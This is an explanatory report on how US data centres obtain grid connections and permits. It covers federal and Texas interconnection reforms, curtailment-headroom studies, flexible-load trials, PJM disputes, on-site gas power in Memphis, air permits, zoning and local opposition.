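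The longer deadline is easier to defend, because a real project can easily run more than six months late waiting for a transformer, and a developer that lost its capacity for that reason might have to start again. But a project its developer has quietly abandoned can now hold capacity for two years before the utility has to report it. A shorter limit with exceptions for proven equipment delays would have dealt with both cases, though someone would have had to verify the delays.

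Texas is trying to remove speculative projects through an audit ordered by the governor. Developers must disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community, and those that refuse could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Novaknown reports that ERCOT expected to examine about 250 to 300 projects, totalling around 200 GW of demand, before their studies begin. An audit can expose weak projects whose owners could afford a fee, but unlike a fee, it also delays sound projects.

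### Group studies, deadlines and fast lanes

On 18 June 2026, the day FERC issued its orders, the Texas commission approved ERCOT's first group study, known as Batch Zero (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*). The group study should avoid many of the restudies that the old one-at-a-time method caused.

If a few large projects withdraw after the study, the remaining ones may still have to share the cost of a line bigger than they need, or wait while engineers redesign it. Group studies also add a delay, because a developer that misses one group has to wait for the next. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that applications for the next Texas group were due to open in summer 2027. A project that became ready in October 2026 would therefore have to wait at least eight months before it could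 apply.

ERCOT can approve part of a request early. Energy Central's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas' grid* gives the example of approving 100 MW of a 500 MW request, which may be all the data centre can use at first. This helps only where the network already has some spare capacity.

Fixed deadlines address a simpler problem, the time an application waits before anyone works on it. FERC found that studies already take about nine months in some regions with dedicated large-load procedures. Cutting them to 90 days would save about six months. That is about 12 per cent of the 51-month wait for a new substation in the earlier example, and construction would take just as long. A grid company with too few engineers may also meet the deadline by doing a less thorough study, or avoid it by refusing to call an application complete, so that the 90 days never begin.

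Texas's Senate Bill 6 has an unusually strict rule for missed deadlines when a new data centre wants to share the output of an existing power station. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement once it has all the information, and the commission then has 60 days to decide. If the commission does nothing, the arrangement counts as approved. This gives officials a strong reason to act on time, but a staff shortage could let a risky project through.

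SPP's fast-track process studies a data centre and its power station together in 90 days. It also lets the station start supplying the grid before it has finished the standard connection process, provided that its output stays within the data centre's hourly forecast. Developers therefore avoid waiting in two separate queues, as well as some upgrades that separate studies would have required. The process does little for developers that are still waiting for a gas turbine or can't find any generation. It may also slow projects in the ordinary queue if the same small team of engineers handles both.

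FERC has treated SPP's process as a model for other regions, though it still wants SPP to consider alternatives to new lines more consistently. For a data centre that is ready to build, a process like SPP's is probably more useful than a general study deadline, because it can also reduce how much new network the project needs.

### One federal standard or regional variety

The Energy Department has practical grounds for preferring common rules. A developer comparing sites in five regions has to learn five sets of forms, deposits and study methods. These differences also encourage extra applications, because nobody can predict where they will get an answer first. Common rules would make it harder for states to compete for data centres by asking for less financial security. Duplicate requests are perhaps the best argument, since only a national register could show that requests in Texas and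 Ohio are for the same data centre.

Uniform rules have not prevented longer waits for power stations. FERC has had national rules for their connections for more than 20 years, yet the typical wait has more than doubled. Other causes, such as the growing number of applications, may explain most of the increase.

A single procedure would also have to accommodate differences between regions. California's operator has no formal application process for transmission service, so a rule written around such applications would need changes to work there. New England has few data centre proposals and less need for an elaborate system. Letting regions set their own procedures also allows experiments. If FERC had written a national rule first, SPP might not have tested the fast lane that FERC now recommends to others.

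The stronger case is for setting some rules nationally and leaving others to the regions. A common definition of a large load, a shared register of duplicate requests and published study times would reduce the regions' flexibility only slightly. Study methods and the choice between group and individual studies depend much more on the local network. FERC's orders tend toward this division, but they let each operator adjust even the definition of a large load and don't create a shared register.

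### The position at the end of November 2026

Developers still faced different rules in different regions. In *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for*, Allsup (2026) called the landscape "more fractured than ever" on 30 November. The company behind the 300 MW example could get a 90-day study from SPP if it brought generation. In California it would apply to whichever company owned the nearby transmission lines, and in Texas it might have to wait for the next group. FERC's orders do not cover the regions that serve the remaining third or so of US electricity demand, including Texas and much of the Southeast. FERC has kept its national rulemaking open and encouraged utilities outside the six regions to propose their own changes.

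Nobody has yet measured a change in waiting times. ERCOT has not finished its first group study, and the Texas connection rule is only ten weeks old. SPP's fast lane could provide the first evidence of how long the new studies actually take. The full wait will take longer to measure, because a data centre that entered SPP's process in 2026 and needed a new transformer would be unlikely to open before 2029.

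## Can a data centre connect sooner by cutting demand at peaks or bringing its own power?

Faster studies save months, but a long new power line can add years to a data centre's wait to connect. A developer may be able to avoid some of that wait by giving up part of the firm service that makes the line necessary. It can agree to draw less from the grid when power is short, or generate power on its own site.

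### Why a full grid has room most of the year

Grid companies build for the busiest hour, so much of their equipment stands idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found that average demand was only 53 per cent of peak demand across 22 large US balancing areas, territories in which one operator keeps supply and demand equal from minute to minute.

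Suppose a grid can supply 10,000 MW, and its existing customers use all of it in their busiest hour. A 300 MW data centre then connects on the condition that it never pushes total demand above 10,000 MW.

| Demand from existing customers | Room left | Cut the data centre must make |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 MW | None | 300 MW |
| 9,900 MW | 100 MW | 200 MW |
| 9,800 MW | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| 9,700 MW or less | 300 MW or more | None |

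If existing demand exceeds 9,700 MW for only 40 hours a year, the data centre can run at full power for the other 8,720 hours. Most of the cuts during those 40 hours are partial, but the site has to be ready to draw nothing from the grid in the busiest hour.

The same reasoning applies to local lines. In the earlier two-line example, the grid company could offer only 100 MW of firm service because one line might fail. With non-firm service, the data centre could draw all 300 MW while both lines worked and drop to 100 MW soon after a failure. On the earlier assumptions, not having to wait for a third line would save three years, compared with nine months for faster paperwork. The site would still need its own substation, because it would need a transformer even if it agreed to cut demand.

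### The Duke estimate

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for the 22 areas, which together serve about 95 per cent of the country's peak load. They took each area's highest summer and winter demand over that period as its limit. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted the energy above the limit, which the new customers would have to give up. They raised the new load until the energy given up in an average year reached a chosen share of what the new customers could have used.

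| Share of energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per cent | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5 per cent | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1 per cent | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A 100 MW data centre that always runs at full power uses 876,000 MWh a year. Cutting that by 0.25 per cent means giving up 2,190 MWh, as much as a complete shutdown of about 22 hours. In the study, the cuts are spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the site's power. The site loses more than half its power in 12 of those hours.

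The 76 GW is about 10 per cent of national peak demand. At the 0.5 per cent level, PJM had the most room, at 18 GW, followed by MISO with 15 GW and Texas and SPP with about 10 GW each.

Norris and colleagues left out the transmission network, and they warn that their figures do not accurately estimate the load that grids could add. A region may have idle power stations in April but no line that can carry their output to a developer's site. The researchers also ignored how long power stations take to start up or change their output. However, they did not count the reserve capacity that operators keep above past peaks, and including it would leave room for more load.

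The averages also don't show how much the cuts vary from year to year. The limit is the highest peak in nine years, so the cuts are concentrated in the years when demand came close to it. A data centre that plans for 85 hours of cuts could face many more in a severe summer.

### What later models found

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) tested the idea with a more detailed model from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works closely with utilities. The model calculates hour by hour how to run the country's power stations, its batteries and the links between 16 regions. The researchers kept the power stations that existed in 2024, added new load wherever the grid had most room for it, and cut that load only when nothing else would balance the system.

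| New load | Energy given up | Average hours a year with some cut | Longest cut in any region | Regions with at least one cut deeper than 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | Under 0.1 per cent | 2 | 3 hours | 7 of 16 |
| 50 GW | Under 0.1 per cent | 16 | 8 hours | 14 of 16 |
| 100 GW | 0.5 per cent | 146 | 43 hours | 15 of 16 |
| 150 GW | 1.5 per cent | 459 | 137 hours | 15 of 16 |

If cuts are limited to 0.5 per cent of a data centre's annual energy, the two studies give similar results. Duke found room for 98 GW and the EPRI model found room for 100 GW. Johnson and colleagues object to measuring cuts by that percentage. A limit of 0.25 per cent could mean a single 22-hour shutdown or 175 hours with one-eighth less power, and a data centre would need different equipment for each. A useful contract would therefore also state how deep, long and frequent the cuts may be.

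Location is a bigger problem for the hopeful estimates. EPRI expects data centres to add 49 GW of peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Going by announced projects, about 13 GW of that will be in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, but in the model, the grid there has room for less than 4 GW. If developers build where they have said they will and nobody adds power stations, data centres in that region would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. Developers still choose such places because they also need land, water, workers and fibre-optic cables.

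In September 2026 a group of companies including Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the software firm Emerald AI launched an alliance to promote flexible data centres. They say the existing grid could take roughly 100 GW of them. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the practical figure is about half that, even with ideal locations. They call their results an upper bound because the model leaves out power lines within each region and uses only one year of weather. But they also assumed that no region had spare reserves in 2024, so a region that did would have more room than the model shows. Neither figure is a reliable limit for planning, and a utility would have to study its own network.

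Meeting new demand from existing power stations can also raise emissions and prices. In the EPRI model, each extra megawatt-hour causes up to 24 per cent less carbon dioxide if companies can build new power stations than if existing ones supply all the extra electricity. Relying on existing stations barely changes wholesale energy prices at 50 GW of new load but raises them by 28 per cent at 150 GW.

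The best kind of flexibility differs between grids. In *Shift or curtail?*, Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026) modelled data centres in PJM and South Korea, assuming that 30 per cent of their load must run at once, 50 per cent can wait or move elsewhere, and 20 per cent can stop. In the model, this mix lowered the power system's total cost in 2028 by 6.3 per cent in PJM but only 0.3 per cent in South Korea. Most of PJM's saving came from moving computing work out of congested zones, especially in northern Virginia. Stopping work altogether looked cheapest at first, but became less valuable once the researchers set realistic limits on the length and frequency of cuts.

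### How a data centre can draw less power

A data centre operator can delay or slow its computing, send the work to another site, or run the computers on batteries or generators. The grid operator sees the same fall in demand in each case. Training an AI model is fairly easy to delay, because the software saves its progress at intervals and can resume later. Answering users' questions, known as inference, usually can't wait, but a company can sometimes do it in another region.

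Emerald AI has tested its control software with utilities, chip companies and EPRI. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The team labelled each job with the slowdown its owner would accept, from none to 50 per cent. When the utilities called for a cut, the software paused jobs, lowered the chips' power limits or gave some jobs fewer chips.

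*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in London and a test in which the software redirected live inference traffic from Virginia to Illinois.

| Trial | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 GPUs | 25 per cent less power for three hours, on two days |
| London, December 2025, long cuts | 96 newer GPUs, 130 kilowatts | 10 to 40 per cent less power for 2 to 10 hours |
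| London, December 2025, surprise emergency | The same 96 GPUs | 30 per cent less power within 40 seconds |
| Virginia to Illinois | A cluster in each state | 10 per cent of live traffic moved during a winter peak |

The London cluster received more than 200 power targets and met them all. During a long cut in its power use, its most important jobs kept 98.8 per cent of their normal performance, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026).

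These trials are good evidence that software can follow a grid operator's instructions quickly and accurately, but weaker evidence that a whole data centre could do the same, since the 300 MW example site would draw over 2,000 times as much power as the London cluster. Emerald AI sells the software and helped choose the London jobs, which were mostly training and fine-tuning. None of the cuts came close to the 90 per cent that the EPRI model requires in most regions. In the two-line example, the site would have to shed 200 of its 300 MW if a line failed at peak, and a 40 per cent cut would shed only 120 MW.

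A planned cut must also be smooth. Data centres have suddenly disconnected from the PJM grid during faults, which made the disturbances worse. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects regulators to soon require data centres to stay connected through brief faults. A site that can lower its demand on request may still be unable to do this.

The cost of lost computing can be estimated roughly from a GPU's power use and rental price. In London, each GPU and its share of the supporting equipment used about 1.35 kilowatts, so one megawatt-hour would run about 740 GPUs for an hour. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price), that computing is worth about $2,200. A 100 MW data centre that gave up 0.25 per cent of its energy would then lose about $5 million a year in sales. Opening a year earlier would let it sell up to $1.9 billion of additional computing, before paying for chips and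 power. Even if the assumed price is far off, a few cuts would cost much less than a long wait.

Batteries can cover the hours that need the largest cuts, if the cuts are short. A battery would have to store 2,400 MWh to run the 300 MW site for eight hours without grid power. If software first reduced demand by 40 per cent, 1,440 MWh would be enough. Backup diesel generators could also supply this power, but their air permits usually restrict them to emergencies and testing. In 2023 Virginia's environmental regulators dropped a plan to let data centres use diesel generators when the grid was under strain.

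### Why some operators refuse

Data centre companies promise customers that the computers will stay on, and may owe penalties if they fail. Many also rent space to several tenants, who would have to agree on which of them cuts demand and who gets paid for it. Norris and colleagues found that traditional programmes for cutting demand paid too little to make up for these risks.

Whether a data centre will accept payment to cut its demand depends partly on how much its computing earns. One cryptocurrency miner in Texas earned more in one month from cutting its demand than from mining Bitcoin, and at times shut off 95 per cent of its load. An AI company whose chips bring in far more per hour has less reason to accept such payments, but it might make the same cuts without payment if that got it a connection years earlier.

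How easily a data centre can cut demand also depends on the kind of computing it does. EPRI estimates that inference, the work of answering users' requests, accounts for about 60 per cent of the energy an AI model uses in a year and training for about 30 per cent. If companies use more of their chips for inference, less of the load will be easy to delay. Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that customers who need instant or highly reliable answers may refuse to let an operator slow their jobs at a single site.

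Operators also want to know what they are agreeing to. Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that data centre companies and utilities still lack common operating guidelines. In Britain, a non-firm customer may have to cut all of its demand, typically without payment. A developer can't easily borrow against a contract like that unless the grid company estimates how often cuts will happen.

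In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely, and to cut demand in grid emergencies. Those cuts are a condition of connecting, so agreeing to them doesn't get a developer connected sooner.

### Non-firm service and the dispute over PJM

FERC has approved a non-firm transmission service for large loads in SPP, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Such a service lets the developer open a data centre sooner in exchange for a less certain power supply.

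In PJM, FERC dealt first with data centres co-located with power stations. On 18 December 2025 it found PJM's terms unjust and unreasonable because they were unclear about what grid service such a customer had to buy. Transmission companies had differed in how they treated some developers. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a law firm's guide to the order, lists the four services that FERC told PJM to offer.

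| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Full network service | Firm service for the whole site, with charges based on its total demand |
| Interim non-firm service | An early connection with possible cuts until the upgrades for full service are ready |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount of firm power from the grid, with a penalty for exceeding it |
| Non-firm contract demand | Power for short periods when the grid has capacity to spare |

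Suppose the 300 MW data centre stands beside a new 250 MW gas plant. The data centre could reserve 50 MW of firm power, and PJM would plan lines and buy generating capacity for only that amount. If the gas plant broke down, the data centre would have to cut its demand by up to 250 MW unless non-firm power was available. The developer might avoid a costly network upgrade, but it would have to install controls that stop the site from drawing more grid power than it is allowed.

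FERC also limited a way of avoiding transmission charges. Under rules from 2004, customers in PJM could subtract their on-site generation from the peak demand used to calculate their transmission bills. A large data centre could therefore avoid most of these charges while still depending on the grid for backup. FERC told PJM to keep the old rule only for customers below a new size threshold and to phase it out for the rest over three years.

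Co-location with an existing power station also takes generation away from other customers. If a 1,000 MW nuclear plant starts to supply a 300 MW data centre next door, it has only 700 MW left for everyone else. FERC's order requires the plant's owner to pay for any grid upgrades needed to keep the system reliable, but those upgrades do not replace the lost generation.

PJM next proposed that large loads bringing no new power supply could connect if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). A data centre with matching new generation would be exempt.

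The argument for the plan is that PJM is running short of power stations. PJM holds capacity auctions to pay generators to be available in a future year, and in the December 2025 auction it bought about 6,600 MW less than its reliability target. Existing customers would share a higher risk of blackouts if PJM gave every new data centre firm service anyway, but data centres may lose years if they have to wait for new power stations. Curtailing data centres first when power is short would protect households, allow earlier connections and give developers a reason to pay for new generation.

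On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that the main reasons were that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. States regulate retail service, and a rule about which retail customers lose power first comes close to doing the same. In utility law, a rule is discriminatory if it treats similar customers differently without a good reason. In the busiest hour, a megawatt used at a new data centre strains the grid as much as a megawatt used at a ten-year-old one, but PJM can reply that it had already planned enough capacity for the older site and that the new one causes the shortage.

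FERC had ordered PJM to offer interim non-firm service only ten months earlier, and in June 2026 it had pressed all six operators to offer more flexible services. The decisions are easier to reconcile if it matters whether the customer has a choice. A co-located data centre can choose full network service and wait for the upgrades, whereas PJM's later plan required data centres that arrived without new generation to accept curtailment.

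The decision leaves the matter largely to the states, according to the SEJ news digest *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). PJM serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, so a shortage that crosses state borders could fall under more than a dozen sets of rules. A state that exempts its own data centres from cuts would shift some of the risk to neighbouring states.

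In the investment newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, Gayed (2026) considers private contracts a better answer. Three days before the decision, Google and the power company Constellation announced a deal for 890 MW of new nuclear supply. Such deals help, but this one covers less than a seventh of the shortfall in PJM's auction.

The shortage may also be smaller than PJM expected. It had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of capacity, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large loads. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, cites analysts at the bank Jefferies who think the purchase could fall to 630 MW. A rule that ranks customers for years is harder to justify if much of the expected demand was speculative. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load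 interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed in November to study large loads and power stations together in a one-year review. Other operators' filings covered flexible loads and terms for customers that bring their own capacity.

### On-site gas power and the Memphis turbines

A developer can also build its own power station and use the grid little or not at all. Some plan to do so permanently, while others want to run on gas until the grid connection arrives and then keep the equipment as backup. Ireland has made on-site or nearby generation a condition for new data centres.

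The best-known example is Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. xAI says it opened 122 days after work began. The local utility could supply only about 8 MW at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The company got a 150 MW grid connection in May 2025 and began to remove some of the turbines.

xAI started running the turbines without an air permit. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that needed none if it stayed for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. It estimated that they could emit at least 1,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, gases that contribute to smog and irritate the lungs. Nearby neighbourhoods already had poor air.

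In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW, about six months after xAI applied. The permit required pollution controls and limited nitrogen oxides to 87 tons a year. That limit is almost 90 per cent lower per megawatt of capacity than the law centre's estimate. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that turbines don't need permits if they are portable.

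On-site gas gave xAI power very quickly in Memphis, but partly because the company skipped a protective procedure by running the turbines before it had a permit. Waiting for the permit would have delayed it by about six months, still much less than the wait for a long power line. The county could have shortened that delay by reviewing the application while the building was under construction.

On-site power is also expensive. The $600 million estimated earlier for a 300 MW gas plant does not include spare units. Small turbines on trailers arrive sooner, but they burn about 50% more gas per megawatt-hour than a large modern plant that reuses its exhaust heat. Running the 300 MW site on them all year would emit about 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 0.9 million from the more efficient plant.

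Building a gas plant only to cover the hours when the grid is most strained makes even less sense. If the 300 MW site gave up 0.25 per cent of its energy, it would lose 6,570 MWh a year, worth about $14.5 million in computing at the price assumed earlier. A $600 million plant would cost about $60 million a year at a 10 per cent capital charge, before fuel. Pausing computers would be cheaper, unless interruptions cost the operator far more under its contracts than the rent it lost.

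### Does self-supply relieve the grid?

A data centre with its own power station doesn't need the grid's generators, but Johnson and colleagues warn that on-site equipment may simply move the need for new capacity behind the customer's meter, while drawing on the same strained supply chains. Turbines are already scarce, so a data centre that orders one can delay delivery to another buyer, such as a utility.

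An isolated site also needs more spare capacity, relative to its demand, than a shared grid. Suppose the 300 MW data centre uses 50 MW turbines. Six would meet its demand, but its operator might install two more in case one broke down while another was under repair, making 400 MW in total, a margin of 33 per cent. Regional grids typically keep a margin of 15 to 20 per cent, because many power stations back each other up and seldom fail together. Ten isolated sites would need 4,000 MW of turbines, while a shared grid could meet the same demand with about 3,500 MW.

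A data centre developer competes less with utilities for equipment if it uses types they rarely buy, such as small gas engines or fuel cells. Its own supply can then add capacity that nobody would otherwise have built, though usually at a higher cost per megawatt-hour.

Gas supply can also be a bottleneck. The 300 MW site would burn roughly 70 million cubic feet a day in small turbines. In freezing weather, homes need gas for heating and the grid's gas plants run hardest. If the local pipeline has no firm capacity left, the developer has to wait for a new pipeline instead of a power line, or store another fuel on the site.

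Self-supply helps other customers most when the power station is new and stays connected to the grid. Suppose a data centre runs on 300 MW of its own generation and uses software to cut its computing load by 25 per cent in the grid's busiest hour. It could then send 75 MW to the grid for other customers. The data centre would need a grid connection that can carry power out as well as in, and the power station would need its own connection study.

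## How much do planning and environmental permits delay the data centre itself?

Flexible demand or on-site power can shorten the wait for a grid connection, but the developer still needs permission for the building and its generators. How long a US city or county takes to approve the building depends mostly on whether the land's zoning already allows a data centre.

### Three routes through zoning

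Zoning divides a town or county into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. If a district allows data centres by right, planning staff check the developer's drawings against written standards, such as the distance from homes, and must approve a plan that meets them. If it allows them only as a conditional use, which some places call a special use or special exception, the project also needs a decision by a board or council, which holds a public hearing and can attach conditions. If the district doesn't allow data centres, the developer must ask the elected council to rezone the land. The council has wide discretion and can refuse a plan that meets every technical standard.

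| Route | Who decides | Public hearing | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By right | Planning staff | Usually none | 2 to 6 months |
| Conditional use | Appointed board or elected council | Yes | 4 to 12 months |
| Rezoning | Elected council, advised by a planning commission | Yes, often two | 6 to 18 months |

These times are rules of thumb and exclude lawsuits, which can add years. xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024 after 122 days of work. It used an empty factory on industrial land that needed no rezoning. Amazon took the conditional route in Warrenton, Virginia, where the town council approved a special use permit by 4 votes to 3 in February 2023, against the advice of its planning commission. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a study of 46 blocked or stalled projects, reports that in November 2024 voters removed all four council members who had supported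 the permit. The new council reversed the approval, and a court ruled the permit illegal. The project was still stalled more than three years after the council first approved it.

xAI reused a building and Amazon planned a new one, so zoning doesn't explain the whole difference. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, offers a cleaner comparison. For years developers could build there by right in several districts. On 18 March 2025 the county's supervisors ended that, and an identical building on the same plot now needs a public hearing and a vote.

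### Air permits for backup generators

The type of air permit a data centre needs for its diesel generators depends on how much pollution they could emit in a year, which is usually far more than they actually emit. Regulators commonly assume that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year unless the permit sets a lower limit.

Suppose the 300 MW example site has 300 MW of diesel generators without exhaust cleaning, which emit about 6 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. In 500 hours they would emit 900 tonnes, or about 1,000 US tons. In an area with clean air, a data centre generally counts as a major source for its construction permit at 250 tons a year. Where the air already breaks federal ozone limits, the threshold is between 10 and 100 tons a year, depending on how far ozone exceeds the limits.

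The example site is therefore a major source on paper. Its developer can avoid that status by accepting a limit of about 125 operating hours a year in a clean area, or 50 hours where the threshold is 100 tons. Equipment that removes 90 per cent of the nitrogen oxides would have a similar effect. A permit for a minor source often takes a few months. For a major source in a clean area, federal law gives the agency up to a year to decide, and the developer may need months of air modelling before applying.

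Large sources of air pollution also need a Title V operating permit, which lists all their pollution limits in one document. By late 2025, Virginia had issued Title V permits for the backup generators of only two data centre projects, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Builders generally need the construction permit before they install generators. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said they could start earlier on parts of a site that emit nothing, such as the building's shell. This saves time without weakening the limits on diesel exhaust, although an agency may find it harder to refuse a permit once the building is up.

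### When a data centre needs a federal review

Most data centres on private land need no federal environmental review under NEPA, because a county's rezoning is not a federal decision. A review is usually required only if the project uses federal land, affects protected wetlands or receives a substantial federal grant or loan. A project that fills less than half an acre of wetland can often avoid an individual review by using a general permit for commercial buildings, whose environmental effects the Army Corps of Engineers has already studied.

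### How many projects local opposition has stopped

Local opposition is a more serious risk than federal review. Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, counted two US projects cancelled because of local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 would have used at least 4.7 GW.

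Two other organisations publish counts. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts delays as well as cancellations. Its figures for early 2026 are in its *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, published Gutierrez's study and now keeps a tracker. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the tracker's latest results.

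| Tracker | Period | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relae | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | AI projects blocked, withdrawn or stalled |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Projects blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Projects blocked or delayed |
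| Relae | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Projects stopped |

The rows can't be added together. Gutierrez included only projects that were at least 100 MW or that the developer described as serving AI, and left out those that failed for other reasons, such as grid connection. Relae used Data Center Watch as one of its sources, so the two trackers are not independent.

The dollar values are weaker evidence than the counts. Developers announce large sums before they have customers or power. Some cancelled projects would have failed anyway, and others may move to another county. Eleven of Gutierrez's 46 projects had no usable figure for their size, and the entry for Warrenton covers only the $39 million that Amazon paid for land.

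In the earlier cases that Gutierrez studied, developers withdrew 20 projects before a final vote and another 14 were stalled, while boards or councils denied only seven. According to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 16 projects were cancelled in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of them, seven by denying the project and four by banning data centres in their zoning codes. Developers withdrew the other five.

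Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups by the end of March, up from 396 three months earlier. A Gallup poll found that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*.

### Objections to the project and objections to the procedure

Some residents object to what a data centre would do to the area, including its use of water and farmland, its noise and its effect on electricity bills. Water was the most common complaint in a Heatmap analysis of contested projects in 2025, raised in more than 40 per cent of cases. Others object mainly to how officials and developers reached their decisions, often citing non-disclosure agreements or shell companies that hide who will use the site.

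Gutierrez examined seven projects in detail, drawing on nearly 500 documents and using a language model to help sort the arguments. Secrecy came up more consistently than any other concern. But the seven projects were not a representative sample, and Relae advises businesses on their climate and community impacts, so it may gain if developers decide they need help with local engagement.

Secrecy added to residents' complaints about a Google project in Franklin Township, Indiana. For nearly six months, Google applied through a shell company, Deep Meadow Ventures. A local broadcaster revealed Google's role on 1 July 2025, after a resident had requested public records. Residents were already worried about farmland, water and energy, and opposition then spread across party lines. Google withdrew in September, minutes before the council's decisive vote, which allowed it to reapply after three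 months rather than the year required after a refusal.

A council could easily reduce secrecy by requiring the developer to name the eventual user and state the site's peak power and water demand before the first hearing, though a company negotiating for land would lose some bargaining power. Openness would not settle every dispute. Officials in Monroe County, Georgia, publicly refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement with Google for a separate project, but the county still rejected the $6 billion Bolingbroke data centre by 5 votes to 0 in August 2025, largely to protect its rural character.

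A zoning board can respond to objections about noise, for example by setting a decibel limit at the nearest home, but it has almost no control over electricity bills, which depend on state regulators. Residents worried about bills may oppose the building because the zoning hearing is the only meeting they can readily attend. If the state decided before the hearing who pays for network upgrades, the board could concentrate on land and noise.

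Only two of the 46 stopped projects were in communities that ranked in the top fifth nationally for their share of low-income residents, and four were in communities that ranked that high for their share of people of colour. Gutierrez did not study approved projects, so it is unclear from these figures whether developers met less resistance in poorer places. If they did, a system that relies on residents to organise would protect wealthier neighbourhoods better.

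### Local and state pauses

Many local governments have stopped taking applications while they write new rules. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. By then, more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm McGuireWoods.

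Several places acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there. These examples come mostly from Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

| Place | Start in 2026 | Length | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | 1 year | Google had proposed a site in a neighbouring city |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18 months | Officials are writing land-use and environmental rules |
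| New York State | 14 July | Up to 1 year | Covers projects above 50 MW |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | 6 months | Developers had approached neighbouring towns |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Through 2031 | Officials cited limited local water |

A pause of six months or a year is long enough to write standards for noise and setbacks. The pause in Arkansas lasts more than five years, which is effectively a ban for any company choosing a site today.

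New York has the first statewide pause on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state to stop issuing environmental permits for them while officials write rules to protect ratepayers and the environment, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20 MW threshold in June, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature (2026). The same memo lists 15 states with moratorium bills in the 2025–26 session. Maine's legislature approved one, but the governor vetoed it.

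A year's pause may not delay a data centre at all if the grid connection will take longer anyway. The delay is greater where a site has power available, or where the grid company won't order equipment until the developer has its permits.

Seventeen measures on data centres advanced towards ballots during the 2026 election cycle. On 4 November, the data centre trade publication DCD reported in a headline that voters across the country had approved local moratoria and limits (headline carried by *Two days of anti-data center protests planned across Europe*, DCD, 2026).

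### Attempts to speed up approval

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on data centre permits. It covers projects that add more than 100 MW of load for AI or involve at least $500 million of investment, along with the power lines, gas pipelines and other equipment that serve them. Under the order, agencies must look for exemptions from federal environmental review that these projects could use. They must also presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not by itself require a review.

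The executive order removes very little of the delay for a data centre on private land without wetlands or streams, because the president can't change county zoning. It could do more for a gas pipeline or a power line that crosses federal land.

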